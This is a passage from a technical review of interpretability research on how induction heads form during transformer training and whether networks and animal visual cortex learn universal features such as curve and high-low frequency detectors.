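| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00005 |
| 6.9 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | less than 0.000001 |

Between times 0 and 2.3, both strengths grow tenfold, but the loss hardly changes because their product is still only 0.01. With b fixed, the loss starts falling immediately. A network can therefore make steady progress while its loss stays nearly flat.

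Training starts close to a saddle point, where the loss is level but not at its lowest. Barez and colleagues describe theoretical work on simpler networks in which training passes near several saddle points in a row, and at each one the loss changes slowly and then drops quickly. They add that nobody has fully established whether attention heads in realistic transformers specialise in this way.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

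Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, supplied some parts of the induction circuit ready-made to find out which parts delay each other's formation. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had two characters, each followed by a label, then one of the two characters again, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise them.

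The network first learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The researchers repeated the training while "clamping" some activations, which means fixing them throughout training at the values their part of the network would produce if it worked perfectly.

| Parts supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
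|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | A plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying to the output | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Everything except matching | Close to a smooth fall |
| Everything except copying to the output | A smooth fall from the start |

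Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts together cause the delay: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Most earlier accounts focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Researchers often treat attention to the previous token as a sign that an induction head will soon form. Yet supplying that attention pattern perfectly made little difference (second row of the table), because the head must also write the information it retrieves in a form that the next layer can use.

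In 2023, Reddy studied the abrupt formation of induction heads in a small network by tracking measures of the circuit's parts during training. These measures show which parts change together. Clamping can also show which parts must form before the others can.

Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, and these went through a sudden change too. So the sharp change in this experiment can't be due only to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually, as Barez and colleagues propose. Having more induction heads available during training made the change happen earlier, but the finished network works almost as well without most of them. In the full network, which has eight heads in the second layer, removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only 1%, and keeping only that one gave 98% accuracy.

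The three parts also respond to different properties of the data. When the researchers used more kinds of character, the network took longer to learn matching, but not copying. Using more labels made copying much harder, but not matching. Both changes delayed the induction heads. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might also delay induction heads in language models, since it gives the model more tokens to copy.

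### Simpler statistics come first

On the plateau, the network in that experiment was using a cruder strategy. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a task in which they could write down each strategy exactly. Their texts were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every text had its own table of probabilities, so the model had to estimate the table from the text. If there are k symbols and all tables are equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that j comes after i is approximately

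(number of times j has followed i + 1) / (number of times any symbol has followed i + k)

Take the text A B A B A A B A, with two symbols. B has followed A three times and A has followed A once, so the estimate for B is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67. An induction head that spreads its attention over everything that followed an earlier A can supply these counts. The model reached this solution in three stages, which give different predictions for the example:

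| Stage | Basis of the prediction | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 |
| 2 | How common B is in the text | 0.38 |
| 3 | What followed earlier As | 0.67 |

The loss fell quickly between stages and slowly within them. When the task depended on the last two symbols instead of one, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages.

The second stage seems to have delayed the third rather than helped it. Edelman and colleagues trained other models on chains in which counting single symbols was no better than guessing. These models learned the two-symbol strategy much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

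A mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests why. The first training step slightly pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols, but gives the first layer no useful push towards attending to the previous position. The first layer's gradient mostly favours the current position, which leads to counting single symbols. The first layer starts to attend to the previous position only on the second step, when the second layer has begun to match symbols.

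The analysis also predicted that the first layer would temporarily attend three and five positions back as well as one. A symbol usually differs from the symbols one and three positions back if the chain tends to alternate between two symbols, and usually matches them if the chain tends to repeat. Looking three back therefore helps distinguish the two kinds of chain, though less reliably than looking one back. Looking two back is less useful because that symbol usually matches in either kind. Edelman and colleagues found the same attention pattern in real two-layer transformers shortly before the final drop in loss, but the evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear there than in the simplified model.

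### Nineteen directions, three of which matter

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem further in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their network reads a list of items with labels, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of length D, and the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64. The researchers assumed that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the data doesn't change its probability. Under these assumptions, they proved that training can move the weights in only 19 directions, whatever the size of the network. Any other movement would favour some directions in the data over others, but the data is distributed the same way in all of them.

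In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they form an induction head. The first, α, makes each label attend to its item. The second, β, matches the final item to the items that the labels have retrieved. The third, γ, sends the matching label to the output. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way but slightly sooner.

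They also proved that the three always emerge in the same order, first γ, then β, then α. While γ is zero, the output is zero wherever the heads attend, so α and β have no gradient. γ can begin to grow because evenly spread attention already retrieves a little of the right label. While β is zero, the second layer's attention does not depend on what the first layer has retrieved, so α cannot start growing until β does. The second layer therefore starts before the first, as in the analysis of Markov chains.

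Finally, they proved that the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples that time.

### An attention pattern that becomes the most probable

These analyses follow gradient descent step by step, whereas Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, ask which attention pattern is most probable given the training data. They consider a single attention layer that must output the preceding token at each position, as a previous-token head does (they call it a copy head). The tokens are random, so the other tokens carry no information about the correct output.

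The theory is Bayesian. It starts with all the networks that random weights could produce and asks which attention patterns remain likely once the network has to fit P training sequences. If G is the table of how much each position attends to each other one, its probability is proportional to e^−S(G), where

S(G) = ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + ½ ln det(K + σ²I) + ½ Gᵀ C⁻¹ G + constant

Here y is the list of correct outputs, K describes how the outputs of a network with pattern G would vary together, and σ² is an allowance for noise. The first two terms measure how poorly the pattern G fits the training data. The matrix C describes the patterns that random weights tend to produce, so the third term measures how unusual G is among untrained networks. The most probable pattern has the lowest S.

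Because the task treats all tokens and positions alike, Lavie and colleagues consider only mixtures of two patterns:

G = c₁ × even attention to all positions + c₂ × attention to the previous position

They then calculate how S depends on the two amounts. As P grows, the third term stays the same, but the penalty for fitting the data badly rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that even attention adds nothing to the third term and has a penalty of 0.1 per training sequence, while copying adds 24 and has a penalty of 0.02 per sequence. The pattern with the lower total is more probable. With 200 sequences, that is even attention, with a total of 20 against 28 for copying. With 400, it is copying, with 32 against 40. The totals are equal at 300 sequences. If all the mixtures in between have higher totals than either pattern, the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other at that point,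 which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

For softmax attention, the theory predicts such a jump at around 300 sequences in the setting Lavie and colleagues tested. For linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, it predicts that attention to all positions develops first and then gradually shifts towards the previous position. The researchers confirmed the softmax transition both by sampling networks according to their probability and by training them normally. The loss dropped abruptly near 300 sequences with softmax attention and declined slowly with linear attention.

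This adds a second cause of sudden change, since the layer in this study changes abruptly even though it does not depend on another component developing first and is given the right answer at every position. The other studies track change over training steps, whereas this theory describes how a network that has finished learning varies with P, the amount of data available to it. The theory therefore does not describe the path gradient descent takes or how long the network stays on a plateau.

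### Repeated pairs in ordinary text

All of these tasks reward copying by design, whereas a language model can also lower its loss by learning facts and grammar. In 2022, Chan and colleagues studied networks that could also learn in more than one way. Given sequences of images and labels, a network could use the examples in the sequence or store the right label for each image in its weights. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), three properties of the data favoured learning from the sequence: similar items appeared in clusters, items within a class varied, and class membership changed. Each property made stored labels less useful or the examples in the sequence more useful. When a few labels were very common and many were rare, as with words in natural language, the networks learned in both ways.

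Aoyama and colleagues looked for the corresponding conditions in ordinary text. They trained small two-layer language models on a billion tokens each and varied two settings: the batch size B, which is the number of texts per update of the weights, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each text. They then added larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. The start of the rise in prefix-matching scores followed a simple formula:

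updates needed = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 texts per update, it gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. This helps explain why earlier studies reported that they form anywhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, but the researchers had used most of the same models to fit the formula. The formula also remained accurate when they retrained six of the configurations from different random starting weights.

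The formula applies only to models that form induction heads. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. A short context contains few repeated token pairs, so Aoyama and colleagues next kept the context size fixed and selected passages with more or fewer repeats. The number of repeats barely affected when the heads began to form, but it affected how fast they grew and how strong they became. No induction heads formed when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair.

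Experiments with artificial text separated the frequency of repeated token pairs, or how often they recur, from their reliability, or how consistently the same token follows the first. In an article about New York, "New" may be followed by "York" every time, while "the" is followed by a different token almost every time. The researchers found a boundary between combinations of frequency and reliability that produced induction heads and combinations that did not. Other properties of the text, such as how common each token is, mattered only near this boundary. The final loss did not consistently rise or fall with the time of formation, so earlier formation was not always better.

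### Tracing a head to its training samples

If repetition drives the process, some training texts should matter far more than others. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for them in the training data of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if one training sample z counted slightly more:

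influence of z = −(slope of the loss on z) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the head's score)

The slopes are with respect to the head's weights, and H describes how sharply the loss curves as those weights change. Suppose the head has a single weight, H is 4, and increasing the weight lowers the loss on z at a rate of 0.2 and raises the head's score at a rate of 3. The influence is then 0.2 × 3 / 4 = 0.15. A positive value means that training on z strengthens the head.

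The most influential samples were full of repeated structure. Many were LaTeX, the markup that scientists use for formulas, or XML, a format that wraps data in repeated tags. Others were computer code, database rows and meaningless strings that repeated the same few letters. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Samples that strengthened one induction head usually strengthened the others too.

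Influence scores are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining the models through the period when induction heads form. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, slowed their formation, and repeating those samples sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by about 10% to 16%.

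But no small set of samples was essential. The heads ended up with similar scores with or without the changes. Influential samples were spread evenly across the training data, and those from earlier or later stages worked as well as those from the period when the heads formed. The scores rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of samples during that period.

The formula for batch size makes this less surprising. Ignoring 95% of samples is similar to using a batch one twentieth as large, and 20^0.37 is about 3. If the formula applies here, the heads should take about three times as many updates to form, rather than twenty. Repeated pairs are so common in ordinary text that a small part of it is enough for the heads to develop. LaTeX and XML mainly contain more repeated pairs per token.

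Chen and colleagues also claim to have direct causal evidence that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. They measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text with a version of the token-loss difference, which compares the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50. This difference grew more slowly when they slowed the formation of the heads and faster when they sped it up.

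That does not conflict with the Hapax experiment, in which a model trained without a reward for copying could still learn tasks from examples. Both experiments changed how much the model was trained to copy, and the token-loss difference changed accordingly. The causal claim is therefore reasonable for the token-loss difference, but it doesn't extend to few-shot learning.

Even for the token-loss difference, the evidence does not separate the effect of the heads from that of the rest of the network. Repetitive text trains every part of the network that can help with repetition, including neurons, so the data could change both the heads and the token-loss difference without one causing the other. Chen and colleagues accept that such hidden causes remain possible.

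### The heads that form first are not always the ones that stay

The models in that study are small. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten training checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Two, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are standard transformers. The third, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times its average attention to other tokens.

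| Model | Training tokens in total | Two thirds of the final induction heads present by | Overlap of first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6 billion (2.0%) | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 10 billion (0.3%) | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 41 billion (0.8%) | 0.29 |

The last two columns measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so early heads that later drop out lower it. If the first set is A, B, C and D and the final set is A, B and E, two thirds of the final heads were there from the start, but the overlap is only 2 / 5, or 0.4. Xu also compared the final set with the set at the first checkpoint where any head passed the test, which can be earlier than the checkpoint in the third column.

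In OLMo, the low overlap comes entirely from heads that became induction heads later. In the other two models, strong heads also stopped working as induction heads. Early in training, the two strongest heads in OLMoE attended to the correct token 165 and 156 times as strongly as to other tokens, but by the end these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. In Pythia, a head that showed no sign of induction early in training later reached a ratio of 113.

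Some of the declining heads came to attend mainly to the first token, regardless of the text, and removing them no longer harmed induction. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still harmed induction. Finding the earlier copy is one step of the alternative induction mechanism seen in GPT-2, so these heads may have taken on a different role in the induction circuit instead of leaving it. Together with the heads that seem to turn into function-vector heads, these cases show that a head's role early in training is a poor predictor of its role at the end.

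The percentages in the table are imprecise because each final set has only three or four heads, and a single head changes the overlap considerably. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when induction heads were already present, so the public checkpoints don't show when they first formed.

Pythia's earlier checkpoints contain a possible early sign. Xu measured how many independent directions a head's outputs use. For the strongest induction head in Pythia, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's attention was still not selective at 1.1 billion tokens but had passed the threshold by 6.3 billion. The rise is consistent with a circuit that develops before it works. But it also occurs in heads that later take on other functions, and Xu identified it by looking back from the finished model. Barez and colleagues note that nearly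 all such early-warning signs have been identified in hindsight, and that researchers have yet to show that they can predict a change in advance.

### Models with copying built in

If a model forms induction heads because copying lowers its loss, it should form fewer when another component already does the copying. Godey and Artzi (2026) built such a component in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, though their aim was to make training more efficient. In October 2026 they reported results for models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

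A Copy-Paste model has an extra head after its last layer. This head compares the current position with all the earlier ones and spreads its attention over them, but it does not add anything to the residual stream. Instead, the attention on a position counts directly as probability for the token there:

P(token) = (1 − λ) × P(token) from the usual output layer + λ × total attention on earlier copies of the token

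The model calculates a new λ for each prediction. Suppose λ is 0.6, the usual output layer gives "sat" a probability of 0.05, and the extra head puts 0.9 of its attention on an earlier "sat". The final probability of "sat" is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.56.

Godey and Artzi tested their 1.7-billion-parameter models on a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3. The Copy-Paste models had four such heads, and ordinary models trained on the same text had 13 to 15. The Copy-Paste models still copied better. When the whole sequence was 2,048 tokens long, the ordinary model with full attention predicted the repeated half worse than it would have by giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

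The same data therefore produces different numbers of induction heads, depending on what else in the network can copy. The extra head still needs the other layers, because it relies on an earlier head's record of the previous token to point at "sat" after "cat". Of the three parts in the clamping experiments, the design supplies the third, copying to the output, and the model still has to learn the other two.

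Godey and Artzi's work also supports the suggestion that large vocabularies make copying hard to learn. They trained small models on texts that repeat a single random token. With a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens, an ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy, while a Copy-Paste model solved the task at every vocabulary size. For models that read text byte by byte, with a vocabulary of 257, the Copy-Paste model's extra head brought no improvement.

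### From toy tasks to language models

In small attention-only networks trained on artificial tasks, researchers can now explain most of the process. They know which parts delay one another, why the loss stays flat while those parts grow, and which properties of the data slow each of them. The smeared-key experiment suggests that some of this explanation also applies to language models trained on ordinary text. Giving those models information about the previous token made the phase change happen earlier, much as supplying the whole previous-token head in the clamping experiments shortened the drop in loss.

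The theories predict timing less well. Muşat and colleagues proved that formation time grows with the square of the context length, but Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after fewer updates in language models with longer contexts. The results probably differ because the tasks do. In the theory, the network makes one prediction per text, and every additional item is another wrong answer to rule out. A language model makes a prediction at every position, and a longer text contains more repeated pairs to learn from. The proof may be correct for its own setting but wrong about whether longer contexts slow or speed formation in real training.

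For language models, the best-supported findings are therefore empirical. Repeated pairs are necessary for induction heads to form, more pairs make the heads grow faster, and batch size and context size predict when formation begins. No theory yet derives the exponents 0.37 and 0.62, or explains why a billion-parameter model replaces some of its strongest induction heads after they form.

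## Do different networks learn the same detectors, and what makes them form?

Induction heads form in language models of many sizes, and curve detectors form in many image models. The third of the claims made in 2020, universality, is that this is the general rule. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the claim. In the strong version, all networks trained in a similar way learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, networks rely on the same underlying principles, but each implements them in its own, partly arbitrary way.

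Which version is true affects how much work researchers have to do. If the strong version holds, they could catalogue features once, in what Olah and colleagues imagined as a "periodic table of visual features". If universality is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for in-between cases where only some lessons carry over.

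### Curves and frequency contrasts in other image models

The 2020 essay showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reported such low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. The essay called this evidence anecdotal and described two steps towards stronger evidence. Researchers would first need to show that the same features form in many networks, and not just features that are active on the same images. They would then need to show that the weights connecting those features have the same structure in each network.

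*High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly carries out the second step for one family of neurons. It reports individual high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The researchers also split the incoming weights of such neurons into two components in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each time, one component responded to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, and the two had nearly opposite spatial patterns, as in InceptionV1. The clean split in InceptionV1 might partly come from a narrow step between the layers, which forces the weights through a small set of values, but the other networks gave similar components without such a step.

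This is good evidence that several networks build the same detector in the same way. But the researchers were looking for detectors they already knew, and they didn't report what share of each network's neurons had no counterpart elsewhere. The detectors' preferred orientations also vary slightly between networks. All the networks are convolutional and trained to classify photographs, so they have a lot in common before training starts.

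*Universal dimensions of visual representation* makes a broader comparison without choosing the features in advance. According to its abstract, quoted in a LessWrong post, it analyzes hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with varied architectures and training tasks. The networks represented natural images with a shared set of dimensions, although they looked very different on the surface. This supports universality for directions, but it is little evidence of whether the networks compute them in the same way, because different circuits can produce the same directions.

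### Do animals have these detectors too?

Olah and colleagues thought that the strongest evidence for universality would be a feature found first in artificial networks and then in brains. Curve detectors can't provide this, because neuroscientists already knew of cells that respond to curves. However, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied the units of an image classifier as a physiologist would study cells. Many units responded to a particular curvature of an object's boundary wherever the object was, almost as selectively as the best examples from V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system.

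High-low frequency detectors were a better candidate for a prediction, as some neuroscientists had told Olah and colleagues. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of cells in the first visual area of the cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses. For each cell, they used this network to generate 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible but still produced at least 85% of the cell's highest predicted response. They showed such images to the same animals, and the cells responded about as strongly as predicted.

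For many cells, the images had two parts. In one part of its visual field, the cell responded to any crop from a certain texture, while in the other it needed a fixed pattern in a fixed place. About 76% of the cells preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also replaced the bird and the background in bird photographs with stripes. The trained network predicted that 99% of the mouse cells preferred crops with a boundary, whereas most simulated cells of the kind Hubel and Wiesel described preferred a single set of stripes. For 39% of the mouse cells, the stripes on either side of the preferred boundary differed only in width, and for another 38% they differed in both width and angle.

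Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors. The match is only partial, because the mouse cells require a specific pattern on one side, whereas the detectors in InceptionV1 combine fine and coarse texture in general. The frequency preferences also come from the trained network, which is itself convolutional and may have introduced biases of its own. But images built from the two-part description drove the real cells to 86% of their response to the freely generated images, and networks with a different architecture produced much the same images. The two-part structure is therefore well supported, and the preference for fine detail on one side is somewhat less so. Ding and colleagues leave the question of whether primates have such cells to later work.

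Recordings from macaques suggest that "detector" may be too simple a word for many cells in the brain. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes V4 cells that are excited by one kind of feature, such as a certain arrangement of contours, and suppressed by another, equally coherent kind. A cell with a steady background firing rate can signal both. The weighted sum of the curve neuron 3b:379 can also be positive or negative, but ReLU removes the negative values before they reach later layers.

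Another study of macaques fits the weak version of universality. According to its abstract, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, researchers compressed a 60-million-parameter model of V4 cells into models 5,000 times smaller. The small models had similar filters in their early stages but then combined them differently. These are only models of the cells, and the cells themselves may get the same results by other means.

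### Heads recur, but most neurons don't

Researchers have found induction heads in every family of language models discussed so far, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama, InternLM2 and OLMo. Saldaña Ulloa lists them among the established findings that tests on the Pythia models reproduced. Their behaviour is about as universal as that of any known part of a network. Their construction varies more, since some heads in GPT-2 seem to copy a position and others a token. The number of induction heads also depends on the training text and on which other parts of the network can copy.

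Individual neurons recur much less. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training texts. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through five models and calculated how closely the activations of every pair of neurons from different models were correlated. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models. Most of these had a clear meaning, such as a particular token, a position in the text or a point of grammar. A few had recognisable effects on the model, such as switching off an attention head or making the prediction less certain.

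The models may have more features in common than the low percentage suggests. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to a single feature, while each neuron in the second model responds to nine independent and equally strong features. Ignoring ReLU, the correlation between the first neuron and any neuron in the second model that responds to its feature is 1/√9, or about 0.33. A search for matching neurons would probably miss this shared feature. Polysemantic neurons therefore make universality look weaker than it is, at least if features are directions.

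Another, simpler reason heads do better than neurons in such comparisons is that the test for them is far less demanding. A model passes the test for an induction head if any of its heads does a certain job, and many slightly different heads can do that job. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether two neurons respond alike across all kinds of text. If they had tested only whether each model has a neuron for, say, the start of a word in capital letters, the share of matches would almost certainly have been higher.

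### One algorithm with interchangeable parts

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality by training small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task where they could say exactly what a network might learn. The simplest example is addition on a clock face, where 7 + 8 = 3. A network can do this by turning each number into an angle. At 30 degrees per hour, 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. The sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the angle for 3.

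But 150 degrees per hour works just as well. After removing full turns, 7 is at 330 degrees and 8 is at 120, which again add up to 450. The angle for 3 is also 450 degrees, so the answer is the same. Two networks could use the same method with different step sizes, and none of their neurons would match.

Other groups, such as the ways of rearranging five objects, need matrices in place of angles. A representation of a group is a set of matrices that combine in the same way as the group's elements, and most groups have several. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks, across more than one architecture, used one general algorithm based on representations. The representations a network learned, and their order, varied with the random seed. They took these results as evidence for the weak version of universality and against the strong one.

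Even the shared algorithm is open to question. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and found a different algorithm, which splits the group by its subgroups. Two careful teams disagreed about networks this small, so similar-looking diagrams are not enough to show that two large models share a circuit.

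### Edges from the statistics of photographs

If different networks learn similar filters, something they have in common must be responsible. For edge detectors, the best candidate is the images. Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the first visual area respond to short edges at particular angles. They looked for a set of patterns φ₁ to φₘ from which a computer could rebuild any small patch x of a natural photograph, using as few of them at a time as possible:

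loss = ‖x − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₘφₘ)‖² + λ(S(a₁) + S(a₂) + … + S(aₘ))

The amounts a₁ to aₘ differ for every patch, and S(a) is a penalty that grows with the size of a. The resulting patterns were small stripes and edges at many positions and angles, much like the Gabor filters in the first layer of an image network. Principal component analysis, which has no such penalty, gives patterns that stretch across the whole patch.

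A row of four pixels is enough to show why the penalty has this effect. Take one set of patterns that each consist of a single bright pixel, and another set that each cover the whole row: ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1). Both sets can rebuild any row exactly. If S(a) is just the size of a without its sign, the penalties are

| Row of pixels | Single-pixel patterns | Full-width patterns |
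|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ½, ½, −½, −½ | 2 | 1 |

The penalty favours patterns that match what the images mostly contain, whether local events or wide waves. Photographs are full of edges, which are local, so the penalty favours edge-like patterns. Both the penalty and the images are needed to produce this result.

The formula is close to the loss of a sparse autoencoder, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces that line of research back to Olshausen and Field. Their data in 1996 were photographs, and the learned patterns stood for neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder's data are the activations of neurons.

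InceptionV1 learned its filters without any such penalty. Its loss only measured whether it gave the right label, so sparse coding can't be the full explanation for its first layer. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, studied a case closer to ordinary training. They trained a network to sort inputs into classes. Every neuron had a separate weight for every pixel, so the design contained no information about which pixels were neighbours. During training, the weights of many neurons shrank to almost nothing outside one small region, and the region differed between neurons, which brought the network close to a convolutional structure.

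To form these local filters, the network needed the relations among three or more pixels that sharp edges create. When Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the inputs with smoother, Gaussian ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels, the filters didn't form. The experiment shows a clear cause of local filters in a simple network, but the result doesn't extend to detectors in deeper layers, where neurons receive the outputs of other learned filters.

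### All the curves in one branch

A network's architecture can influence where a detector forms. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into four branches, which process the same input separately before the next layer joins their outputs. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that all 30 curve-related neurons of layer 3b, including detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes, are in a single branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If each of the 30 independently had a one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability of all 30 being there would be 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹.

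The true odds are less extreme, because the 30 neurons are not independent. They use many of the same inputs, so once a few form in a branch, the others are more likely to form there too. Voss and colleagues think specialisation happens in roughly this way. If the condensed activations that the branch's five-by-five filters receive happen to preserve a little more about lines and small curves, curve neurons can form there more easily, which then makes it worthwhile to preserve more about curves. They offered this loop as an intuition and didn't track it during training.

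The curve branch may instead specialise in curves because its filters are larger than its neighbours' and so suit curves better. Voss and colleagues reply that the matching branch of the previous layer, 3a, also has five-by-five filters but specialises in colour. It contains all nine of that layer's detectors for colour against black and white, and no curve detectors.

AlexNet's first layer has two branches, one of which learns black-and-white Gabor filters while the other learns blurry colour detectors. The same split appears whenever someone retrains the network, and also in other two-branch architectures and in training on photographs of places. Voss and colleagues suspected that unbranched networks contain the same division in a hidden form. They analysed the weights between the first two layers of the unbranched InceptionV1 and found that the main difference in how neurons connect was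 between colour and black and white. The second-largest difference seemed to be between fine and coarse patterns. They reasoned that a first layer with four branches might split by fineness as well as colour, and a small network they built to test this did.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) describes more examples from later layers, where polysemantic neurons make the pattern hard to see directly. Branches therefore seem to sort features that would have formed anyway, which helps explain why the curve detectors sit together but not why the network has them.

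### Following features across checkpoints

To see features form, researchers must recognise the same feature at different stages of training. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint doesn't work well, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, because two autoencoders number their features differently and learn partly different ones. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one set of features to all the checkpoints together. For a given input, each feature has one strength across all checkpoints but a separate direction for each. If a feature's direction has length 0 at the first checkpoint, 0.1 at the second and 2 at the third, the feature formed mainly between the second and the third.

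In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through the training of language models. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones came later. The conference version relates this to two stages described in earlier work, a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase. The order was similar in the Markov-chain experiments, where the model counted single symbols before it formed an induction head.

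*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the method to Pythia checkpoints and finds that features gradually shift from particular tokens to general categories. One early feature responds to the word piece "ans", as in "vans". Later features include detectors for nouns made from verbs, such as "arrival". Features kept changing in this way after accuracy had levelled off. The crosscoders reconstructed activations less accurately when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Replacing the real activations with these reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 0.35, compared with mostly less than 0.2 for closer checkpoints.

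Neither method shows why a feature forms at one time and not another. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, come closer to this by measuring where the loss is pushing. They chose 12 concepts in advance, such as parts of speech and types of name, and trained probes to find each concept's directions at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Then they calculated how much of the slope of the loss lies in those directions:

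engagement = log₂(share of the squared slope in the concept's directions / share expected for random directions)

If a concept has 16 directions in a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, 16 random directions would contain 16/2,048, or 0.78%, of the squared slope. If the concept's directions contain 6.25%, eight times as much, the engagement is 3. Wang and colleagues subtracted the engagement of a control probe, trained on labels assigned to words at random, to correct for probes that merely memorise words. They call the result Concept Energy.

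Concept Energy reached its first peak before the probe's score rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in the model with 410 million parameters, and for 9 in the model with 1 billion. For parts of speech and categories of noun, it then declined while the probes continued to do well, perhaps because the model had already learned what was needed. For word frequency, it rose again late in training.

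These results suggest that the loss starts to depend on a concept before a probe can read the concept well. But the evidence is about timing, and the researchers didn't change the loss or the data to see whether the feature would still form. The method lets researchers look for the pressure that produces a feature separately from the feature itself, and it isn't specific to language.

### How well is the formation of curve detectors understood?

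Researchers know much less about how curve detectors form than about how induction heads form. They have held parts of the induction circuit fixed during training, worked out the order in which its parts develop, and changed the training text to see when the heads fail to appear. The main studies of curve detectors examined finished networks, and no published work seems to follow the ten neurons in 3b, or their counterparts in other networks, from random weights to working detectors.

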